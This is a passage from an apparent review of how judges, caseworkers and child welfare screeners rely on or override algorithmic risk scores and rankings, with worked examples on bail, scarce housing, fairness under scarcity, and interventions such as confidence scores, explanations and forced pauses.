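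The change matters for defendants between the two cutoffs. If the judge puts each of 100 defendants at 20% risk after considering everything, including the recommendation, releasing them all would lead to 20 offences, a loss of 60. Detaining them all would mean a loss of 80, because 80 of them would not have offended. Release is better for the public, but the judge feels it as a loss of 100, so she detains them. In the records, she would appear to trust the system more than she does.

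A case Albright cites shows where such a loss might come from. The Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

In the model, a recommendation to release can also distort decisions. If the judge expects an extra loss of 2 for wrongly detaining someone whom the system recommended releasing, her cutoff rises to 50%. Public blame is unlikely to be the source of this extra loss, since hardly anyone finds out that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Albright's model, in which a recommendation to release reduces the judge's loss when a release goes wrong, fits Kentucky better. If that loss fell from 3 to 2, her cutoff would rise from 25% to 33%.

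The model doesn't say how much harm the distortion does. In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, the judge and the system each see one number, drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1, and the defendant will offend if the two add up to at least 1. The system recommends detention when its own number is above one half. With the costs used above, the results for every 100 defendants are:

| Situation | Cost to the public |
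|---|---|
| The judge decides without a recommendation | 37.5 |
| The judge gets a recommendation and fears no extra blame | 18.8 |
| The judge expects an extra loss of 2 | 19.1 |
| The judge never goes against a recommendation to detain | 21.9 |

Here the advice halves the loss, and fear of blame reverses only a little of that improvement. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some other settings, recommendations make decisions worse, no matter how the designer chooses when to give them. They also show that if judges are too reluctant to go against recommendations to detain, the system should usually recommend detention less often.

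### Elections and political cover

If judges follow advice to avoid blame, they should follow it more when voters are paying attention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this with bail judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. It compared 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who didn't, using data from 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Over the whole period, judges released about two-thirds of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

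Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and shortly afterwards their decisions returned to normal. The algorithm's accuracy didn't rise and fall with the election, and the judges' beliefs about its accuracy probably didn't either. The model of recommendation-dependent preferences easily explains the change. If the approaching vote raised the extra loss from 2 to 5, the judge's cutoff would fall from 17% to 11%.

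It is less certain that the recommendation itself caused the extra detentions. Before an election, a judge may fear any release that goes wrong, whatever the algorithm recommended. If the weight she gave to any offence after release rose from 3 to 6, her cutoff would fall to 14% even without a recommendation, and many of the extra people she detained would be ones the algorithm also considered high-risk. Either way, the judges' own interests changed their decisions. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra detentions brought no obvious gain in safety, though a small gain could be hard to detect with 17 judges.

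Fear of blame can also make judges more lenient. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, with no provision for reductions. Offenders just above the cutoff received sentences 34% longer than those just below. But after the state introduced the score, the average sentence for sex offenders and the share sent to prison or jail both fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whose crimes featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s. They doubt the alternative explanation that judges learned sex offenders were less dangerous than they had assumed, because the score only ranks offenders and gives no probability of reoffending.

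### Different aims

A judge can also override a score she believes is accurate. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so Virginia's system for nonviolent offenders gave them high scores. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame for their crimes. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old will probably reoffend and still think prison is the wrong punishment.

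Stevenson and Doleac estimated that the scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and lengthened their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. A researcher who counts every override followed by a new crime as a mistake judges these decisions by only one of the aims that sentencing law allows.

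Some departures from the scores are harder to justify. Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparities did not change statewide but grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because black defendants had higher scores. Judges in these courts were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high score.

Trust and accuracy may still explain part of what happened in Virginia. The reform didn't clearly reduce reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac take the decline as a sign that judges didn't find the scores useful. Reoffending is also hard to predict. Even Stevenson and Doleac's own model explained less than 3% of the variation, although both it and the official score could separate higher-risk from lower-risk groups. Judges who had noticed how weak the predictions were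 would have been right to rely on them less.

### Measuring accuracy when only releases show outcomes

To find out whether judges should have followed the scores more, researchers need to know how accurate both the judges and the scores were. But researchers, like judges, see outcomes only for released defendants, a limitation known as the *selective labels problem*. The two main studies of accuracy address this problem differently.

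Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment in the Dane County trial to compare judges' errors between its two groups. If the outcome is missed court dates, a judge can make two kinds of error. One is to give a signature bond to someone who then misses court, which is visible in the records. The other is to impose cash bail on someone who would have returned without it, which is not. The number of these hidden errors equals the number of defendants who would have returned on a signature bond, minus the number who got one and did return. The first number is unknown, but because of the random assignment it should be about the same share of both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

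Imai and colleagues' counts are enough to do this calculation.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 of 943 (23.1%) | 221 of 948 (23.3%) |
| Signature bond, returned | 487 of 943 (51.6%) | 484 of 948 (51.1%) |

With the PSA, visible errors rose by about 0.2 percentage points. Correct signature bonds fell by about 0.6 points, so hidden errors must have risen by the same amount, making the judge's total error rate about 0.8 points higher. The margin of error for these counts is roughly seven points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues report no significant improvement in accuracy, but a trial of this size could have missed a useful one. The method assumes that seeing the PSA affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

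Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how accurate the PSA would have been on its own, because no group of defendants had their bail set by the PSA alone. The range was narrow enough to show that the PSA's recommendations were less accurate than the judge's decisions for missed court dates and new violent crime, mostly because the PSA recommended cash bail for people who didn't need it. The judge's low reliance on the PSA therefore looks reasonable, but the court records don't show whether the judge had a correct belief about its accuracy and acted on that belief.

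This comparison depends heavily on the PSA's cutoff. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge working without it imposed cash bail in 25%. About 6% of defendants were linked to a new violent crime, so giving everyone a signature bond would have been right about violence roughly 94% of the time. A harsh cutoff does badly on that measure even if the scores rank defendants well. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations were probably too severe unless the county put very heavy weight on preventing new crimes. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used the trial's data to look for new recommendation rules that would be very likely to do better than the existing one.

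### Judges who override well and badly

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, remove the effect of the cutoff by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they ask how many would have misbehaved if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but releases more of them, performs the same as the algorithm by this measure.

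A study of 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020 found that the judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The judges still took the algorithm into account, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the point where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

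The selective labels problem returns here, because judges detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, and no one can observe how those people would have behaved. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or commit a crime, a misconduct rate of 20%. The algorithm would instead release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 70 of those 80, of whom 11 misbehaved, and detained the other ten. The algorithm's misconduct rate would be 14% if none of the ten would have misbehaved and 26% if all of them would have, so the judge could be better or worse than the algorithm.

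Other judges' decisions can narrow this range, because the city assigned judges to cases almost at random. Suppose that among defendants with equally low scores, judges who release 85% see misconduct in 15% of the people they release, and judges who release 95% see it in 17%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 18%. The algorithm's misconduct rate would then be 18%, compared with the judge's 20%. Angelova and colleagues made similar calculations for many score cutoffs. Without using the random assignment, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

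"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" estimates that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The percentages of judges account for sampling error, but the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the better 10%.

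These results are compatible with those from Dane County, because an algorithm can rank people well and still give poor recommendations if its cutoff is in the wrong place. The mid-Atlantic algorithm ranked defendants better than most judges did at the same release rate. In Dane County, a single set of recommendations with a harsher cutoff than the judge's own produced more errors.

Different aims, such as sparing young defendants, are probably less of a reason that some judges did badly in this city than in Virginia. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results for missed court dates and new crimes separately, and among defendants of the same race or age.

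The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so how much they relied on it doesn't explain the difference either. They differed in how well they chose which recommendations to override, which seems to have depended on how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to imitate each group's decisions using only the information available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so the additional information they considered was helping them, while the worse judges did worse than theirs and would have done better to ignore that information.

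In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting money bail, while the worse judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They were more likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups had similar amounts of experience.

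The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant on pretrial release was accused of a serious violent crime. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright points out that the judges could also have feared blame, if such a crime draws public attention to lenient judges. Under either explanation, judges would detain more people without getting better at choosing whom to detain, so it is hard to tell the two apart from court records alone.

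A second randomised trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, makes it easier to study what judges know beyond the score. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that the Utah judges made their first decision about release from written files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the same material, including the police account of the arrest, so they can compare decisions in cases that looked alike to the judge. They could not do this in Dane County, where a defence lawyer might mention a job or a family that never appeared in the data.

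## Allocating scarce services with ranked predictions

When a housing official has ten free rooms and more than ten households that need one, giving a room to one household means another goes without. A judge, by contrast, can release one defendant without having to detain another. Agencies with too few places often use software to rank everyone by a predicted score, then offer places from the top until they run out. The cutoff depends on the number of places, so a recommendation to refuse someone means only that enough other people ranked higher, and one more free room can change it to a recommendation to accept.

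### Ten rooms for a hundred applicants

Suppose 100 households apply for ten rooms, and a system ranks them to identify the ten in greatest need. Five of those ten households appear in its top ten. If the rooms go to the top ten, the system makes five correct grants and 85 correct refusals, so it is 90% accurate even though half the rooms go to households outside the neediest ten.

The accuracy is high because refusal is the correct decision for 90 of the 100 households. Drawing ten names at random would, on average, find one of the ten neediest households and correctly refuse 81 others, for an accuracy of 82%. Even a list that missed all ten would be 80% accurate. A list that finds *k* of the ten has an accuracy of 80 + 2*k* percent, because each miss counts as two errors, one for the household left out and one for the household given its room.

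A more useful figure is the share of places that go to people in the greatest need, which is 50% for the system and 10% for the random draw. This figure also depends on the number of places. Suppose the neediest households are spread through the ranking like this:

| Position in the ranking | Households | Among the neediest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 6–10 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
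| 21–100 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

If the city found ten more rooms and used the same ranking, it would reach eight of the ten neediest households instead of five, but the share of rooms going to those households would fall from 50% to 40%.

### What to trust in a ranking

This list is 90% accurate overall, but a household in the top ten has a 50% chance of being among the neediest. An official who trusts the list at 90% overestimates that chance by 40 percentage points. She should base her trust on how well the system orders people near the cutoff, where her decisions can change who gets a room.

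Each override swaps one household for another, so she has to judge both. Suppose she wants to give the tenth-ranked household's room to the eleventh. Going by the list alone, this would be a slight mistake, because it lowers the chance of housing one of the neediest from 40% to 30%. Now suppose a landlord tells her something about the eleventh household that is twice as common among the neediest as among the rest. The odds that this household is one of the neediest rise from 3:7 to 6:7, or a 46% chance, and the swap becomes worthwhile. To justify replacing the tenth household with one from the bottom 80, she would need evidence more than 26 times as common among the neediest as among the rest. She should therefore trust the list a great deal about which households belong near the bottom, but very little about whether the tenth is needier than the eleventh.

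A caseworker who overrides the ranking may meet only one of the two households affected. The applicant at her desk can explain what the file leaves out, but the household she would displace cannot. If the office reviews her overrides by checking only whether the people she brought in were needy, it will miss the cases where she displaced someone needier.

### Need and benefit

Even a perfect ranking of need may not put first the people a service would help most. Suppose one household has an 80% chance of sleeping outside if it isn't given a room and a 70% chance if it is, because it would probably lose the room within weeks. For another household, the chances are 50% and 10%. The first household is in greater need, but a room would reduce the second household's risk by four times as much.

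*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of system for allocating services to the unemployed. *Profiling* systems predict what will happen to a person without help, while *targeting* systems predict the person's outcome under each available programme and pick the one with the best predicted outcome.

Ferzana's *Beyond Accuracy: A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Allocation-Aware Healthcare AI* simulates hospital triage with 500 imaginary patients competing for 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds. One policy gave places to patients whose predicted risk exceeded a threshold, until the places ran out. Another gave them to the patients whose risk would fall most if they received a place, with extra weight for severe conditions. Both used equally accurate predictions, but the second policy produced 18–25% more benefit, and its advantage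 grew as places became scarcer.

The comparison favours the second policy because Ferzana scored both policies on the quantity that the second was designed to maximise. A real hospital would have to estimate how much each patient would gain, which is harder than estimating risk. The simulation also includes no clinicians, so it can't show whether they would follow either list.

An official might override a list ranked by need without distrusting it. She can believe that the ranking is perfectly accurate and still want to give the room to a lower-ranked household that would benefit more from it.

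### A limited number of overrides

Managers may limit how many of these exceptions they tolerate. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who can make up to *K* overrides over *T* periods. In each period, two households compete for one place, and the standing rule gives it to the needier one. Half the time, that household would also benefit more, so there is no reason to override. The rest of the time, the official sees how much more the other household would gain and decides whether to use an override or save it.

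Her best policy is to override only when the gain is larger than the value of keeping the override for later. Let *W*(*n*, *k*) be the extra benefit she can expect from having *k* overrides with *n* periods left. If there are *n* periods left including the current one, she should override when the gain is at least

*W*(*n* − 1, *k*) − *W*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)

For example, suppose each period is a day and we measure gains in extra months of stable housing. An override gains nothing on half of all days, two months on a quarter, and ten months on the remaining quarter. An override saved for the last day therefore gains an average of three months (0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10). With two days left and one override, she should use it for a gain of ten months but not for a gain of two.

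With three days left, her threshold is 4.75 months if she has one override and 1.25 months if she has two. She would therefore turn down a two-month gain if she had one override but accept it if she had two. Her opinion of the rule is the same in both cases, so anyone who inferred her trust in it from her overrides would be wrong in at least one case.

If every gain were ten times as large, the official's thresholds would be too, and she would override in the same cases. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that the rate of overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on its scale. She should wait if a few cases offer enormous gains, but has less reason to do so when most gains are similar. In a simulation with 20 periods and five overrides, she saved most of her overrides for the end if the gains had a heavy tail, and spread them almost evenly if the tail was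 thin.

The model assumes that she knows exactly how much each override would achieve and faces a hard limit. Real limits are usually vaguer. For example, a supervisor may start asking questions.

### Departures from routine in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there, working without advice from an algorithm, placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The researchers used a small decision tree and 34 facts about each household to reconstruct the caseworkers' usual practice, and counted every departure from it as an override. By this measure, 21.3% of placements were overrides, although some of these may be errors in the tree's predictions. The share was 23.4% with a simpler tree and 18.8% with a more flexible model.

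Caseworkers' decisions depended on where there was space. They sometimes placed a household in a shelter when the usual practice pointed to transitional housing. The odds of such a placement were 19% lower when about four more people than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. This fits the model, in which free places make an override easier, but it would also fit almost any explanation in which caseworkers notice empty beds.

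Overrides also varied by weekday and month. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. If caseworkers overrode the usual practice in 21% of cases on the other weekdays, the Monday rate would be about 25%. Compared with October, when the federal fiscal year starts, the odds were 30% lower in November and 41% lower in December. If caseworkers' trust in the usual practice were constant, they would override it equally often across weekdays and months, given a similar mix of cases.

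The mix of cases may have differed, though. Households that waited through the weekend could have arrived on Monday in worse condition, with more circumstances that the routine didn't fit. Pokharel and colleagues say their data can't separate this explanation from a limited budget of overrides, and they present the calendar pattern only as a description.

The pattern doesn't fit a shrinking budget of overrides very well either. If caseworkers had been using up a yearly allowance, overrides should have been rarest at the end of the fiscal year. Instead they fell in November and December and then mostly recovered, and by September the odds of an override were only about 12% lower than in October. The model also produces only slightly more overrides early on. In the most front-loaded published example of its two-period version with one override, the official overrides about 34.5% of the time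 in the first period and 32.8% in the second.

The records provide stronger evidence about which households the caseworkers chose. The households they moved up to transitional housing had a higher estimated gain from the move than nearly all of 1,000 random groups of the same size, and were less vulnerable. Caseworkers seem to have departed from routine to help people who would benefit more, even though others were in greater need. The households they moved down to shelters did not differ significantly from random groups in how much they gained or lost.

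### Child protection workers and risk scores

Child protection agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a survey that found 11 American states were using predictive analytics in child welfare by 2021.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who screen calls to a child welfare hotline see a score based on the predicted risk that a child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a period in which 92.5% of reports came with a score. If the foster care score was 18 or higher, the system labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

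During this period, the system miscalculated some information about families' past contact with the agency, so some scores were wrong. The workers could still open the correct records. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they used these records and their own experience, sometimes to screen in families with low scores.

This is useful evidence that workers can tell good recommendations from bad ones on the job, because the errors were accidental and the workers weren't taking part in a test. But their ability to do so depended on having a more accurate version of the data than the system had. If a mistake had been in the original records, the workers would have seen the same wrong data as the system.

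Saxena and Guha describe a study in which workers had little information about how the same tool worked and considered it unreliable. Another study they describe found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. So workers had little trust in this tool, and some of their overrides were well chosen.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised field experiment in another American county, with a sample of 4,681, that measured what happened to the children. Teams of about five workers had a few minutes to discuss each report and decide whether to investigate, and they investigated about 30%. For a random set of families, they could also consult a tool that scored each child's risk of entering foster care within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. The score used past records that the workers could already look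 up. Teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions.

Children whose cases were reviewed with access to the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The teams investigated more of the children who came to harm and fewer of the healthier ones, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool led them to talk more about family structure and recent changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score spared the teams from having to piece together a family's history and left more time for the new allegation.

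A measure of how often workers follow the advice would miss most of this. A team might see a high score, look into the reason for it, learn that the dangerous adult had moved out, and decide not to investigate. The switch fraction would count that as rejecting the advice, even though the score led the team to the information that decided the case.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the tool did better than the scores alone would have. No cases were decided by the scores alone, so this estimate depends on assumptions about what investigations would have achieved. The estimated reduction in injuries doesn't depend on those assumptions because it comes directly from the random assignment. Gaps in harm between groups of children, such as those by race and family income, were about half as large with the tool, but these reductions were not statistically significant.

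### Employment offices that ignored or enforced the predictions

In a 2005 trial, caseworkers in Swiss employment offices hardly relied on a system's predictions about jobseekers. Behncke and colleagues randomly gave half of the caseworkers in several offices a system that predicted how each jobseeker would fare under different programmes, such as language courses or job search training. The sample was 35,390 jobseekers, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*. Caseworkers were free to ignore the predictions, and those who had them chose programmes in much the same way as those who didn't.

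Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers either ignored the system or were sure that their experience was a better guide. That confidence had little support, since earlier Swiss studies had found that caseworkers seemed to match people to programmes no better than random assignment would have. But the trial couldn't show that following the predictions would have helped, because hardly any caseworkers changed a decision in response to them.

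Some caseworkers may also have had goals other than the outcome the system predicted. The system was designed to get people into work, and Swiss law emphasises a rapid return to employment. In a survey about their main goal for low-skilled clients, only about 25% of caseworkers chose a rapid return to work. About 35% chose lasting employment, and 40% chose improving the client's personal situation, a goal for which the predictions might be of no use even to a caseworker who believed them.

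The United States took the opposite approach in 1994 with a national system called Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services. It ranks new claimants of unemployment benefits by the probability that they will use up their entitlement, then refers them to services from the top of the list until the places are full. By design, referrals follow the ranking almost completely, whatever staff think of the predictions.

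One evaluation, based on random assignment in Kentucky, found that the programme shortened people's time on benefits by 2.2 weeks. Another, using state administrative records, found reductions of up to half a week. These figures measure how referral affected the people referred, but they don't show that the list picked the people who would gain most. Behncke and colleagues cite research in which a person's risk of long-term unemployment was not closely related to how much a programme helped them. The Swiss caseworkers, in contrast, were free to ignore predictions of how much a programme would help.

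Enforcing a ranking also has drawbacks. It prevents staff from using what they learn in person about a client's motivation, and it can make them feel subordinate to a computer. In Canada, frontline workers saw a planned system as a threat to their jobs, although it would have left them full discretion. Their resistance and concerns about data security stopped the project before anyone tried it in the field.

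### Scarcity, accuracy and gaps between groups

Strictly following a ranking also affects how places are shared between groups. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue in *The Accuracy Trap* that a more accurate ranking widens the relative gap between groups, and does so most when places are scarce.

Their main simulation has 20,000 people in two equal groups. Each person has a true level of risk, which averages 0.8 in group A and 0.3 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The system sees a score that mixes the true risk with random noise:

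score = *ρ* × true risk + √(1 − *ρ*²) × noise

At *ρ* = 1 the score is the true risk, and at *ρ* = 0 it is pure noise. Everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff gets a place. As places become scarcer, the cutoff moves up into the tail of the distribution, where even a modest difference in averages makes one group much more common than the other. For high cutoffs, the ratio of the two groups' chances grows roughly in proportion to

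exp(cutoff × *ρ* × difference in average risk)

Accuracy and scarcity therefore strengthen each other's effects. Moon and colleagues repeated the analysis with real records of 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency and about 135,000 American breast cancer patients. The table gives each group's chance of selection when the scores have no added noise.

| Share of people selected | Simulation: group A / group B | Toronto: inner / outer city | Breast cancer: Black / White patients |
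|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.4% / 92.6% | 97.0% / 93.9% | 96.8% / 94.8% |
| 25% | 32.9% / 17.1% | 32.6% / 21.5% | 37.3% / 23.3% |
| 5% | 7.4% / 2.6% | 9.1% / 3.2% | 8.8% / 4.5% |

In the simulation, members of group A are 5% more likely to be selected when almost everyone gets a place, and nearly three times as likely when few people do. The size of the disparity depends on how it is measured. When 95% of people get a place, 2.6% of group A and 7.4% of group B miss out, so members of group B are already nearly three times as likely to be refused. The gap in percentage points is 4.8 in both the first and last rows. Moon and colleagues argue that the ratio of selection chances is the better measure when places are scarce, because it reflects how closed the service is to each group.

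Adding noise narrows the gap. When *ρ* is 0.2 and there are places for 5% of people, the model's equations give selection rates of about 5.5% and 4.5%. But only about one place in ten would go to someone who was among the riskiest 5%. In the simulation, group A has more people at high risk, so a perfect ranking should select more of them. The gap is unfair only if the measured risk is a poor guide to who should get a place, perhaps because it reflects past inequality or doesn't account for who would benefit.

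In the breast cancer data, Black patients were about twice as likely as White patients to be selected when places were scarcest, and also about twice as likely to die of the disease within five years (10.7% compared with 5.5%). If selection meant faster treatment, a noisier ranking would make selection rates more equal, but fewer Black patients would get that treatment, despite their higher mortality.

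The Toronto figures are less certain. The risk score was the share of a family's case notes in which a language model found no progress towards the agency's goals. At the strictest cutoff, the percentages amount to about 16 families from the inner city and 13 from the outer city. In both sets of real data, the researchers varied accuracy by adding noise to an existing score. The results show that adding noise reduces the gap between groups, but they don't show what a better model would do, since it might also rank the groups differently.

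These calculations allocate places by score and represent human discretion only as random noise, unrelated to a person's circumstances. The caseworkers in St. Louis chose households with more to gain, and the call screeners in Allegheny County corrected for bias in the tool's recommendations, so their overrides were not random. Overrides can also be prejudiced. If the housing official made exceptions mostly for group A, her discretion would widen the gap, whereas the noise in the simulation can only narrow it.

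## Attempts to bring reliance into line with accuracy

A city that wants its housing officials to use advice better can try to change their trust in the system, their discernment, or the time and effort it takes to follow or override a recommendation. The table's baseline is the official who follows the advice in half of the 38 disputed files, whether it is right or wrong.

| Change | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Files right out of 100 |
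|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 24 | 7 of 14 | 75 |
| More trust | 19 of 24 | 11 of 14 | 78 |
| More discernment | 16 of 24 | 3 of 14 | 83 |

More trust helps here only because the system is more accurate than she is. If it were right in 60 files instead of 80, the same increase in reliance would lower her score from 65 to 62, while more discernment would still raise it.

Making overrides easier can lower accuracy when the user underrates the system. The official who wrongly thought the system was right in only 60 files still followed it in 34 of the 38 disputes, because her manager required a form that took 20 minutes to write for each override. If she chose her four overrides no better than chance, she got about 79 files right. Without the form, she would override the system in every dispute and drop back to 70. The office would need to correct her belief before it scrapped the form.

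### Confidence scores and withheld recommendations

Confidence scores can help an official decide which advice to follow, but they mislead her if they are too high. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, simulated two AI assistants, one with accurate confidence scores and one that was overconfident. When the overconfident assistant displayed 90%, its answer had on average only a 77% chance of being right. An official who is 80% sure of a different answer should keep it, but she would switch if she believed the displayed score.

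Accurate scores don't stop general trust from influencing people either. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose fictitious patients using the assistant with accurate scores and rate their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each case. When their trust was low, the doctors rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% at other times. The comparison is observational, so some of the difference may come from other differences between more and less trusting doctors.

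Across three versions of this experiment, trust correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the advice. These figures aren't comparable with Patton's average of 0.15, because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged all the decisions made at each level of trust before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the variation between people and between cases.

An office can also hide weak recommendations. If the housing office showed advice only for families, where the system is more accurate, an official who always followed it would get 82 files right, the same as an official who saw all the advice but knew to ignore it for single adults. An official who followed half of all contrary advice at random would improve only from 75 files right to 76.

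Withholding also hides most of the system's mistakes from the official. She would see six wrong recommendations in 100 files instead of 20, and in the low-trust example based on Raji and Liu's model, her chance of following contrary advice would settle at 0.77 instead of 0.70. However, an official with good discernment could do worse. If her errors are independent of the system's, she would no longer see its correct advice on about eight single adults whom she would misjudge on her own.

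### Explanations and the used-car experiment

Early researchers on explanations hoped that people who could see the reasons behind a recommendation would spot the bad ones, but by 2021 the results were disappointing. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had no connection to how the algorithm worked. In another experiment it cites, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. A later meta-analysis found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

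One possible reason is that a system's explanation of its answer often contains nothing a person can check. If the housing system displays "the eviction letter gives a date of 4 May", the official can check this by opening the letter. She learns something about the software from "income history contributed 30% of the score", but nothing new about the family.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis plan recorded beforehand. They recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars but did not do so professionally. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and the AI's advice, and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. The advice was right for 75% of the listings, according to three automotive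 experts.

One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Plus explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
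| Plus both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column appropriate reliance, but it is the share of decisions that were correct. That share rose by about five points because people followed the AI more, and the AI was usually right. The group with the most information followed right advice 12.8 points more often than wrong advice, only slightly more than the 11.6 points in the group with the least. All four groups would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

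The statistical evidence for the individual features is weaker than it appears in the table. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, an effect that just passed the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025). The effect of the separate verdicts did not pass (p = 0.074). Participants also never answered without the advice, so the study could have missed a small improvement in discernment.

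Showing the two separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed. It then raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the AI more. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake.

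Participants did not change their decisions when they saw the verdicts conflict. That was sensible in this experiment, because errors were no more likely when the verdicts conflicted. In a working system, errors might be more likely in those cases. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict implies about reliability.

### Deciding first and waiting

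Other designs, called *cognitive forcing functions*, make people think before they can accept the advice. In the best-known kind, people give a preliminary answer before they see the recommendation, so that they form a view the system hasn't influenced. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but took people more effort.

Having people decide before they see the algorithm's advice doesn't seem to be enough to bring reliance into line with accuracy. It made no clear difference to accuracy in Fogliato's experiment. All the participants in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments decided first, but their trust still affected which advice they accepted.

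A forced pause works by removing the time an official would save by accepting a recommendation without considering it. If she can accept it in one second, considering it for ten takes nine seconds longer. If the screen makes her wait ten seconds anyway, considering it during the wait takes no extra time.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested delays based on how much participants trusted an AI that advised them on science questions. When trust was above 8 out of 10, participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice. This reduced over-reliance and made final decisions more accurate. When trust was below 5, participants saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice appeared, which did not help. The message was also untrue, since the AI was doing no further reasoning, so a public office could hardly use it even if it had worked.

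A pause is unlikely to help someone who has nothing useful to think about. In ten seconds, a housing official can reread a letter but can't phone a landlord.

### Explanations that adapt to trust

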